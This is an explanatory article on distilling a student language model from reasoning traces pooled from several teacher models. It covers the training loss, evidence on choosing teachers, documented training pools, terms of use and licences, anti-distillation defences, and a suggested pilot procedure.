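# Training one language model on reasoning traces from several others

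## What it means to pool reasoning traces

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since late 2024, developers have trained many such models to write out long working before answering questions in mathematics, programming or science. This working is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. It can run to thousands of tokens, and it often contains false starts and changes of method as well as the steps that lead to the answer.

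A developer who wants one model (the student) to reason like another (the teacher) can collect the teacher's traces and train the student on them. This is a form of distillation, which means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or token probabilities. Pooling is distillation with several teachers, usually from different model families. (A family is a set of models from one developer that share a base model or training lineage, such as Alibaba's Qwen models or OpenAI's GPT-OSS.) The developer gathers the teachers' traces into one pool, discards those that fail a check, and trains the student on some or all of the rest.

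### The training step

The student begins as a model that can already write fluent text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to predict the teacher's text token by token. For one problem and one trace, training minimises the token-level cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid s, t_{<j})$$

Here $s$ is the problem, $t_1, \dots, t_J$ are the $J$ tokens of the teacher's trace and final answer, and $t_{<j}$ are the tokens before position $j$. The student's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$. The student assigns probability $p_\theta(t_j \mid s, t_{<j})$ to the teacher's next token, given the problem and the teacher's preceding tokens.

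The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal. A token the student gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss sums surprisal over only the tokens in the response. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) masked the loss on the question, so its students were trained to write solutions but not to predict problems. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a 314-billion-parameter model, describes the same rule for conversations, where only the assistant's tokens count.

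This formula gives every token equal weight, whether it belongs to a mistake or to the decisive step, so developers have to judge quality earlier, when they choose which traces to include. During training, the student also predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text, whereas in use it must continue its own text, including any mistakes.

### One problem, three teachers

Suppose a developer asks DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) and GPT-OSS-120B how many positive integers below 1000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, and samples four solutions from each. The correct answer is 400. Sampling involves chance, so even the four solutions from one teacher will differ.

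Suppose the problem is to count the positive integers below 1000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. One trace might start from 999, subtract the 499 even numbers and the 199 multiples of 5, and add back the 99 multiples of 10, which were subtracted twice. Another might count four in every ten, since only numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 qualify. A third might use Euler's totient function, which counts the positive integers up to $n$ that share no factor with $n$ other than 1, and compute 1000 × 1/2 × 4/5. Researchers pool traces largely in the hope that a student model gains from seeing several such methods.

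Some traces will omit the step of adding back the multiples of 10 and end at 301. The answer filter compares each final answer with 400 and drops these. The comparison can be rule-based. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the model of that name, describes a grader that extracts the answer from a marked box and checks whether it equals the known one. A filter like this doesn't check the working, so a trace that wrongly counts up to and including 1000 stays in the pool, because 1000 − 500 − 200 + 100 is also 400. If three of the twelve traces fail, the student trains on the remaining nine, which are different continuations of the same problem.

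Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, ran this pipeline on 540,000 problems from an online mathematics forum. They prompted DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B for up to 32 solutions per problem, with more attempts at harder problems, and used another model to judge whether each final answer matched the expected one. Filtering reduced DeepSeek-R1's solutions from 4.2 million to 2.7 million and QwQ-32B's from 1.0 million to 0.5 million. An intermediate version of the resulting 14-billion-parameter student won the AIMO-2 competition, solving 34 of 50 unpublished problems.

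But for nearly two-thirds of the problems (some 350,000 of 540,000), the team either had no answer from the forum or had converted a proof question into one with a numerical answer. They treated the most common answer among the candidate solutions as correct, so for these problems the filter tested whether the teachers' attempts agreed with each other.

### Ways to use a pool

With several teachers to hand, a developer has five main options:

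- Fine-tune one student on every surviving trace from every teacher, mixed together (union training).
- Keep one trace per problem, chosen by some score, and train on those.
- Train a separate copy of the student on each teacher's traces and then average the copies' weights.
- Have the teachers write a single trace jointly, for example by taking turns.
- Let the student write the text and have the teachers score each token of it (on-policy distillation).

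Union training is the simplest of these and the natural baseline for the others. In effect, it fits the student to a mixture of the teachers, each weighted by its share of the tokens left after filtering. That share depends on how many solutions the developer sampled from the teacher, how many passed the filter and how long they were. The weights can therefore arise without anyone choosing them, and a teacher with long solutions and a high pass rate can dominate the pool even if the developer sampled equally from every teacher.

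### From translation to reasoning

Training on a teacher's written output is older than reasoning models. Earlier distillation usually trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities over all possible outputs. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) proposed a simpler method for machine translation, in which a trained teacher translates the training sentences and the student is trained on those translations with the ordinary loss. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher and translated almost as well.

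A single output shows only a small part of what a teacher might write. In Kim and Rush's German–English experiments, the teacher gave the translation they kept an average probability of only 1.3%. They mentioned drawing random samples from the teacher as an alternative, but found that the one high-scoring translation worked well. Reasoning pipelines have mostly used random sampling, with many samples per problem.

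Another advantage of written output is that a student can train on it whichever model family the teacher belongs to. Each family splits text into tokens differently, so probabilities over one family's vocabulary don't line up with probabilities over another's. The vocabularies that *Motif 3* compares range from about 129,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V4 to 262,000 for Google's Gemma-4.

The method came into large-scale use for reasoning models in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and several smaller models, based on Qwen and Meta's Llama, that it had fine-tuned on R1's traces. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek trained these smaller models on 800,000 examples that it did not publish. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning alone on a small model, which practised on problems and received rewards for right answers, but distillation from the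 strong teacher did clearly better.

Other groups then tried to reproduce the unpublished data. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ showed users their full traces, so anyone could collect them. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) describes four generations of one such public corpus, which grew from 17,000 examples to 1.2 million. The 7-billion-parameter students trained on them improved from 14.3% to 69.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition. These corpora tended to rely on one teacher at a time, first DeepSeek-R1 and later QwQ-32B. Moshkov and colleagues mixed traces from two teachers in April 2025. A month later, in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected verified answers from three teachers to the same 1.89 million queries, but kept the three sets separate to compare them.

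### Pools that developers have documented

By the end of 2025, large model releases were commonly trained on traces from several model families. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes fine-tuning on over 18 million samples, with GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models among the teachers. Two other reports give enough detail to show which teachers supplied which parts of the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers NVIDIA's larger successor to Nano. The table lists the main parts of each pool; the Olmo figures are for its 7-billion-parameter version.

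| Release | Domain | Teacher | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Mathematics | QwQ-32B | 753,000 |
| | Code | QwQ-32B | 556,000 |
| | Precise instruction following | QwQ-32B | 359,000 |
| | Chat, safety, multilingual, tables | DeepSeek-R1 | 283,000 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Mathematics with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.8 million |
| | Mathematics without tools | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 1.9 million |
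| | Competitive programming | GPT-OSS-120B | 3.5 million |
| | Terminal use | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 370,000 |
| | Chat | GLM-5 | not stated |

Olmo's whole pool holds about 2.27 million examples, of which QwQ-32B wrote roughly three-quarters. In both releases, the developers mostly divided the work among teachers by subject. A student trained this way learns from several families, but the solutions it sees for any given mathematics problem usually come from only one of them. This is a weaker kind of pooling than the three-teacher example above, and the success of these models is little evidence of whether training on several families' solutions to the *same* problem helps. There are exceptions, such as terminal tasks, where a model works by typing commands into a computer. NVIDIA's team used both Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2 to generate Nano's training runs for these tasks.

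*Nemotron 3 Ultra* and *Motif 3* also describe a later stage of on-policy distillation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* uses more than ten specialised teachers, and *Motif 3* uses seven. These teachers are further-trained versions of the student's own model, so this stage combines specialists from one model family.

### Why developers pool

The division by subject reflects the most common reason for pooling, that no teacher is best at everything. NVIDIA's team chose GPT-OSS-120B for code because of its strong reasoning and "good verbosity", and used other teachers for mathematics and chat. Tian and colleagues' comparison, which trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model separately on each teacher's answers, gives some support to this reasoning. The student of Qwen3-235B-A22B scored higher than the student of DeepSeek-R1 on the 2024 competition problems (79.4 to 70.9), but lower on MATH500, a set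 of 500 mostly easier problems (93.9 to 95.8). However, the student of a third teacher, AM-Thinking-v1, came first on all four benchmarks, and a developer with a teacher like that has less to gain from dividing subjects among several.

Another reason to pool traces is that one teacher may solve problems that another fails. Suppose two teachers each solve 60% of the problems in a set. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the problems, so at least one solves the other 84%. If they fail on the same problems, the pool still covers only 60%. Real teachers presumably fall somewhere in between, since problems that are hard for one tend to be hard for others. Sampling the first teacher again is an easier alternative to adding a second. Guha and colleagues found that sampling many answers per question from a single teacher could enlarge a dataset at least sixteenfold,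 with significant gains for the student.

Pooling traces can also be convenient, because running a large teacher over millions of problems is expensive and public datasets already exist. Olmo's developers took most of their mathematics traces from OpenThoughts and used QwQ-32B only to redo the incomplete ones. Motif's developers built their fine-tuning data mainly from NVIDIA's published Nemotron datasets. A developer who reuses published traces also accepts the publisher's choice of teachers, and the trained model may pick up some of those teachers' traits.

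More traces do not always help. After the main round of fine-tuning, Olmo's developers trained the model further on traces from Qwen3-32B, a capable reasoning model, and its performance got worse.

### Pass@1 and the AIME

Claims that one pool beats another usually rest on a measure called pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a problem is right. Evaluators estimate it by sampling $k$ answers to each of $N$ problems. If $c_i$ of the answers to problem $i$ are correct, then

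$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{c_i}{k}$$

Pass@k, by contrast, credits a problem if any one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

The problems very often come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is an integer, so it is easy to grade automatically. Each year has only 30 problems across two exams, and "AIME 2024" and "AIME 2025" each mean all 30 from that year. A single problem therefore changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

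In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used for sampling. Pass@1 on small benchmarks such as AIME 2024 varied by 5 to 15 points. Moving one model to different hardware shifted its score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging scores over at least ten runs.

Averaging over many answers reduces the noise from sampling, but not the uncertainty from having few problems. Tian and colleagues drew plenty of answers, 64 per question, but their best student led the next by only 4.9 points on AIME 2024, or about one and a half problems. Another set of 30 problems of the same difficulty might have narrowed or reversed that lead, though the same student's 10-point lead on AIME 2025 makes a reversal less likely. Moshkov and colleagues addressed this by building a larger test,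 combining two years of the AIME with problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. It has 256 problems, so each is worth 0.4 points.

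## Choosing the teacher models

A stronger model solves more problems, so it supplies more correct traces, but a smaller model may learn little from the stronger model's written reasoning. A high leaderboard rank therefore doesn't guarantee a good teacher. Researchers test this by giving several teachers the same problems, training a fresh copy of one student on each teacher's traces, and comparing the students.

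### Eleven teachers, five students

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested 55 pairings of teacher and student. Each of 11 reasoning models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, wrote one long solution to each of 5,000 mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned five base models (models trained only to continue text) separately on each teacher's solutions. They ran the experiment three times with newly sampled solutions, for a total of 165 fine-tuning runs, and averaged the results.

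The table gives seven of the 11 teachers, ordered by their own scores. The last five columns give the scores of the students trained on each teacher's traces. Every score is an average over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and AMC 2023, an easier competition that feeds into the AIME.

| Teacher | Parameters | Own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
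| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 235B | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
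| Magistral-Small | 24B | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 30.6 |

QwQ-32B scored six points below Qwen3-235B-Thinking, but all five of its students outscored Qwen3-235B-Thinking's, by 5 to 8 points. Its three smallest students also outscored those of DeepSeek-R1, a model about 20 times QwQ-32B's size, by 3 to 5 points. The two teachers' Qwen3-14B students were level, and R1's Llama student was one point ahead. The smallest teacher, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, produced the study's best Llama and Qwen3-4B students.

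Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus produced the worst student in every column, and GPT-OSS-120B produced the second worst. Phi-4's result is less surprising because it is a fairly weak solver. GPT-OSS-120B is a strong solver, but its students always did worse than those of Mistral's Magistral-Small, which had the lowest score of any teacher.

A rank correlation puts a number on how little the teacher's own score helps. It is 1 if ordering the teachers by their own scores gives the same order as their students' scores, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Worked out over all 11 teachers, it is 0.49 for Qwen3-14B, 0.34 for the Llama student, 0.24 for Qwen3-4B and roughly zero for the two Qwen2.5 students. With so few teachers, even 0.49 could be chance. (The rank-surprisal ratio, which Yang and colleagues compute from the student's own predictions on a trace, managed 0.86 on average.)

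Yang and colleagues conclude that a teacher's value depends heavily on the student. Their scores support this more for the good teachers than for the bad ones. R1 ranked second of the 11 teachers for the Llama student and third for Qwen3-14B, but only sixth or seventh for the other three students. GPT-OSS-120B and Phi-4 were the bottom two for every student. A developer can therefore reasonably use someone else's results to rule out a teacher, but should be more cautious about using them to choose the best one.

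Choosing a teacher from the student's own family isn't a reliable rule either. Yang and colleagues suggest that traces from distant families are harder to learn from because their reasoning patterns are unfamiliar. But the Llama student scored higher when trained on traces from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model (28.2) than on traces from Nemotron-Super (23.7), a 49-billion-parameter NVIDIA model built on Llama. And Qwen3-235B-Thinking was a mediocre teacher even for Qwen students.

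These results come from 5,000 problems in one subject, a small set compared with the corpora developers use for releases. Although GPT-OSS-120B did poorly here, NVIDIA chose it as the teacher for competitive programming in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. Small gaps in the table also deserve little weight, since a single AIME problem moves the four-benchmark average by 0.8 points.

### The same question with more data

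Guha and colleagues, the OpenThoughts team, used about six times as many examples to compare teachers. They built their dataset by changing one step of the pipeline at a time and keeping whatever trained the best student, over more than 1,000 experiments. Each experiment used 31,600 examples, which is halfway between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. They judged this small enough to be practical and large enough to show real differences. The student was always Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored by its average on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. The team held out four more benchmarks until the experiments were over, to check that they had not tuned the recipe to the first eight.

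QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scores higher on the same benchmarks. The team compared teachers last, after using R1 by default to write the answers in the earlier experiments, so they had already chosen the questions on which R1's answers taught the student best. Any advantage from this would have gone to R1, which makes QwQ's result more convincing. However, QwQ and the student are both Qwen models, which may have helped QwQ. In Yang and colleagues' study, R1 was the better teacher only for the one student from outside the Qwen family.

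The three-teacher comparison by Tian and colleagues was much larger, at 1.89 million shared queries, and again used a Qwen2.5 student. They repeated each query until the teacher's answer scored at least 0.9 on an automatic check, so each teacher had a passing answer to every query in the final set. This filtering removes a strong teacher's most obvious advantage, solving problems that others can't, and leaves mainly differences in how the teachers write their solutions.

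The students' scores differed widely depending on the teacher. On AIME 2025, the student of AM-Thinking-v1 scored 72.2, compared with 62.2 for the student of Qwen3-235B-A22B and 52.8 for the student of DeepSeek-R1. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the scores were 65.9, 59.6 and 57.0, in the same order. AM-Thinking-v1 has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the other two teachers.

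AM-Thinking-v1 is also the team's own model, which is a reason for some caution. The team filtered the three corpora by perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal, measured with a separate 32-billion-parameter model. The filter's threshold differed by teacher, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. AM-Thinking-v1's text had the lowest mean perplexity (2.5), which fits the idea that predictable text is easier to learn. But Qwen3's student beat R1's on three of the four benchmarks, even though R1's text had a slightly lower mean perplexity (2.9 versus 3.0).

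Tian and colleagues never pooled the three corpora, so their result doesn't show whether a student trained on all three would have beaten 72.2.

### Comparisons from late 2026

The pattern also holds for models newer than the ones in these early studies. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to answer questions about long documents, using three current teachers that all answered the same questions: Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T. Before training, the student scored 13.7 on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks in which a model must apply rules and facts from a document it has just read.

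| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's median trace (tokens) | Student's median trace (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |

Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher, but its student effectively tied for weakest on CL-bench, scoring 0.1 points, or about two tasks, below the next-lowest student. It trailed Qwen3.8's student by about 59 tasks, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

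Wu and colleagues suggest that trace length explains the result. Each student wrote traces about as long as its teacher's. Kimi-K3 needs few tokens to solve a task, but its student copied the short traces without the ability to reason correctly in so few tokens. In one task, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour who gruffly brushes off anything personal, and the user asked whether he had a spare screw at his house. Both Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8 handled it correctly. Kimi-K3's student wrote 155 tokens of reasoning and missed the rule about personal questions, while Qwen3.8's student wrote 408 tokens, checked whether the question was personal, and passed.

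This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Qwen3.8 is also the only one of the three teachers from the student's model family, so its traces may have been easier for the student to learn. Shortening Qwen3.8's traces, or asking Kimi-K3 for longer ones, would help separate the two explanations.

The best teacher also depended on which benchmark Wu and colleagues used, and on whether they tested the students before or after a further stage of reinforcement learning on the same questions. After that stage, the students of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 scored almost the same on CL-bench (24.5 and 24.6), but the gap between them on CL-bench Life, a companion test built on everyday material, had grown from 2.2 points to 4.7. Before reinforcement learning, GLM-5.2's student scored higher than Qwen3.8's on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench (90.3 against 86.2). But it had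 become slightly worse than the untrained model at following precise instructions, scoring 55.7 on IFBench, compared with 57.7 for the untrained model and 71.7 for Qwen3.8's student.

A larger teacher can produce a less accurate student even when all the models come from the same family. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports nine runs in which Qwen3-4B-Base learned to match the token probabilities of a larger Qwen3 model. The 32-billion-parameter teacher led to the lowest accuracy in all three settings, while the 14-billion and 8-billion teachers were each best in at least one. Each combination of teacher and setting had only one run, so the order of the two smaller teachers may be due to chance.

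*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier paper's experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from a version of itself improved by reinforcement learning, but gained little from a stronger 7-billion-parameter teacher. The 2026 paper proposes ranking candidate teachers by the probability each assigns to reasoning that the student wrote before training. In both papers the teachers supply token probabilities, so the results are only indirect evidence about training on written traces.

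There is not yet a dependable rule for choosing teachers. *Beyond Imitation* (September 2026) lists teacher selection among the field's open problems. It proposes directly testing how well a trace fits the student, by showing the student the first part of a correct solution and counting how often it can finish the rest.

### Whose traces a developer can get

Many of the strongest models can't be used as teachers because their developers don't release their reasoning traces. Anthropic says the visible thinking text from its Claude models is a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and many Claude models omit even the summary by default. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking in 2025, but Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models, according to its *Extended thinking*. A separate model writes the summaries, so a student trained on them would imitate the summariser as much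 as Claude.

Google typically summarises the traces of its Gemini models too, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). OpenAI calls the record a model keeps while working through a task "protected reasoning", and its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* treats this record as information to withhold from users.

Exact reasoning traces seem to train student models better than summaries do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argued for protecting exact traces in particular. O'Shei (2026) describes the experiment behind this argument in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work, and those given exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but Wu and colleagues, who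 have no such interest, also found that a teacher's verbatim reasoning worked better than a polished version.

Complete reasoning traces are much easier to get from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a developer who runs one on its own machines sees every token it generates. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS are all open-weight, and Wu and colleagues trained on the complete reasoning of Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8. Closed models are stronger, but a model's strength is a poor predictor of how well it teaches, so doing without them may matter less than their leaderboard rankings would lead one to expect.

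### Terms of use and licences

A developer who can access a model's text doesn't necessarily have permission to train on it. Google's terms forbid distilling Gemini without permission, though the company also sells distillation as a cloud service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says laboratories routinely use it on their own models, but using Claude for it without authorisation breaks Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's definition of adversarial distillation covers the systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs as well as its reasoning, so collecting only final answers can still count.

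The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a model's licence, like a provider's terms of use, can restrict such training. For an open-weight teacher, that means checking the licence of the exact release. If the traces come from a hosted version, the host's terms matter too, and a published dataset of traces may have its own licence.

An open teacher may itself have learned from a closed one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) also accused Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models. If these accusations are right, traces from Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM may all carry some of Claude's habits, and a developer who pools them for variety would get less of it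 than expected.

### Traces altered to teach badly

Some providers also make the output they do show less useful for training. Google says its real-time defences against distillation "can degrade student model performance". Anthropic says its newer methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent, although that figure doesn't measure how useful the remaining data is for training a student.

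Lightly editing reasoning traces can weaken the students trained on them. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to rewrite traces by removing self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and moving each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it. Most people who compared the two versions thought the rewritten traces were about as informative as the originals. But a 32-billion-parameter student trained on the rewritten traces scored 46.88 on AIME 2024, against 54.17 for one trained on the originals. That gap is only about two problems, but other students also scored lower when trained on the rewritten traces, on coding and science as well as mathematics.

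Other methods change the teacher's wording as it writes. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) show in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that these methods can leave incoherent phrases and repeated loops in the trace. They propose instead to delete a few influential sentences from the finished trace, especially those in which the teacher plans or checks its work. They describe summarising as a commonly deployed protection, while their own method and Ding and colleagues' are research proposals.

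Both proposals leave the final answer unchanged, so an answer filter would not remove the altered traces. The developer would see a highly accurate teacher but a student that performs worse than expected. Running an open-weight teacher locally avoids this problem, as does an agreement with the provider that covers training data.

### A pilot for each teacher

Since published rankings don't transfer reliably, a developer has to try the candidates on its own student. With four candidates, a pilot could go like this:

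1. Drop any teacher whose full traces are unavailable or whose licence or terms forbid the intended training.
2. Screen the rest cheaply. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) proposes asking each teacher to rephrase a sample of problems and measuring the student's average loss on the rephrased text. In its experiments the teachers with the lowest loss trained the student best, and the test needs no reasoning traces and no training. It is safer for spotting misfits than for choosing a winner. In Yang and colleagues' study, a related measure, average surprisal on full traces, favoured Magistral-Small over Qwen3-8B for the Qwen2.5-7B student, and Qwen3-8B proved the better teacher by more than four points.
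3. Pick 5,000 problems from the intended subject and have each remaining teacher solve each one once. Apply the same answer filter to all of them, and keep only the problems that every teacher got right, so that every student trains on the same set.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the student on each teacher's traces, with the same settings throughout. Then repeat the sampling and training twice more. This costs 15,000 traces and three training runs per teacher, or 60,000 traces and 12 runs for all four.
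5. Test the students on problems kept out of training, averaging over at least ten evaluation runs as Hochlehnert and colleagues advise. Score each subject separately, include a test of instruction following, and record how long the students' traces are.
6. Take the best two teachers and train one student on 31,600 examples from each, the OpenThoughts size, to see whether the order holds with more data. This adds about 63,000 traces and two runs. If reinforcement learning will follow in the real project, give both students a short round of it before deciding.

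The pilot requires about 123,000 traces and 14 training runs, plus some spare traces to replace those the filter removes. If the traces average around 4,000 tokens, as responses did in Tian and colleagues' corpora, the teachers would generate roughly half a billion tokens. A single teacher's answers to all 1.89 million of their queries took 7 to 8 billion. Hard mathematics needs longer traces, so using competition problems would increase the number of tokens for both the pilot and the full dataset.

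## What several teachers add over the best single one

A pilot like the one above ranks the teachers. The developer can then take all the traces from the top-ranked teacher or add traces from the others. Adding them is worthwhile only if the resulting student outperforms one trained on the best teacher's traces alone. Outperforming the average single-teacher student isn't enough, because the developer can use the pilot to choose a better teacher than average.

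The effect of teacher variety is hard to isolate because adding a teacher tends to change other things too. If four teachers each solve every problem once, the combined set has four times as many traces as any one teacher's set. With the number of training steps fixed, the student then sees each trace a quarter as often. The combined set may also include problems that the best teacher couldn't solve. Any of these changes could move the student's score even if the variety of teachers made no difference.

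### Four teachers and 200 problems

In *Merge-of-Thought Distillation*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison, as a baseline for their own method of averaging the weights of separately trained students. They took 200 mathematics problems from each of two public collections, BOBA and S1K, and sampled 16 solutions per problem from each of QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. For each teacher, they kept one randomly chosen correct solution per problem and dropped the problem if all 16 were wrong. They then trained three Qwen3 models on each teacher's set alone and on the union of all four. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 16 attempts at each problem.

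| Problems | Student | Before training | Best single teacher | Union | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA | 8B | 71.46 | 71.88 (QwQ) | 72.50 | +0.62 |
| | 14B | 74.59 | 76.98 (Qwen3-235B) | 75.94 | −1.04 |
| | 30B | 75.77 | 78.65 (Qwen3-235B) | 76.67 | −1.98 |
| S1K | 8B | 71.46 | 72.09 (QwQ and Qwen3-32B) | 73.23 | +1.14 |
| | 14B | 74.59 | 76.57 (QwQ) | 76.26 | −0.31 |
| | 30B | 75.77 | 77.61 (Qwen3-235B) | 76.46 | −1.15 |

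The union did best only for the smallest student. Shen and colleagues guess that as a student approaches its teachers in ability, it learns mostly from the teacher closest to it, and the other teachers' traces act as noise. Both problem sets show the same trend, which is some evidence that the effect is real. But the largest gap in the table amounts to little more than one of the 60 AIME problems.

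The team saved each student every 50 steps, up to 250, and reported whichever of the five versions did best on the AIME itself. This inflates every score, but it inflates the best single teacher's most, because that score is the highest of 20 results (four teachers with five versions each) while the union's is the highest of five. The pattern roughly holds when only the final versions in the full results are compared. The union is still ahead at 8B (by 0.6 on BOBA and 0.5 on S1K) and still behind at 30B (by 0.4 and 1.5), but at 14B it is behind on BOBA and level on S1K. The full results also list a higher starting score for the 30B student, 77.09, and compared with that score, union training made the student slightly worse.

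Every run had 250 training steps of 64 traces each, or 16,000 traces counting repeats, but the amount of distinct data differed. One teacher's BOBA set has about 195 traces, so the student trains on each about 82 times. The union has 781, so the student trains on each about 20 times. The 8B student may have gained simply from less repetition. The natural control would have been a run with four traces per problem from QwQ alone. The team had sampled enough solutions to build that set but reports no such run.

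Three of the four teachers are Qwen models, like all the students. Training on traces from the fourth, DeepSeek-R1, alone made every student worse, by as much as 7.5 points. A developer who had run a pilot would have left R1 out, but here it supplied a quarter of the combined traces. The experiment is therefore a poor test of pooling good teachers from different model families.

### One random trace per problem

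There is a simple reason to expect a mixture of teachers to produce an average student. Suppose the student learns to imitate each teacher separately and, faced with a new problem, in effect picks one of them at random. It picks teacher $k$ with probability $w_k$, that teacher's share of the traces. If a student trained on teacher $k$ alone would solve problem $i$ with probability $p_{ik}$, the mixed student solves it with probability

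$$p_i = \sum_k w_k\, p_{ik}$$

The mixed student's pass@1 over all the problems is then the weighted average of the single-teacher students' pass@1, so it can't exceed the best of them. A real student could beat that average if it learned which teacher to imitate on which problem, or if traces from one teacher helped it learn from another, but it could also fall below it if the teachers' styles interfered.

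A baseline in the 11-teacher study by Yang and colleagues comes very close to the average. For each of their 5,000 problems, they had 33 traces, three from each teacher, and picked one at random. This set is the same size as each single-teacher set, and each student trained on both with the same settings, so data size and training steps match. Neither kind of set went through an answer filter. The table also gives results for training on 55,000 traces, one from each teacher for each problem.

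| Student | Random mix (5,000) | Mean of 11 single teachers | Best single teacher | All 11 teachers (55,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2 | 71.5 | 77.4 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 28.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 54.3 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 28.8 | 34.2 | 35.3 |

For every student, the random mix scored between 0.4 and 1.3 points below the mean of the single-teacher results, and between 6 and 8 points below the best. Seven of the 11 teachers produced a better Qwen3-14B alone than the mix did. The mix may fall below the mean because the teachers' styles interfere with each other somewhat. Choosing the best teacher by its test score exaggerates its lead a little, but is very unlikely to add six points, since each result averages three runs.

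The same rule held when Yang and colleagues repeated the test with seven teachers, leaving out two of the best (QwQ-32B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking) and the two worst (GPT-OSS-120B and Phi-4). With the random mix, Qwen3-14B scored 72.8, compared with a mean of 73.0 across its seven single-teacher results, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.3, compared with a mean of 47.6. Both students did better than with the 11-teacher mix, so adding teachers can make a mix worse.

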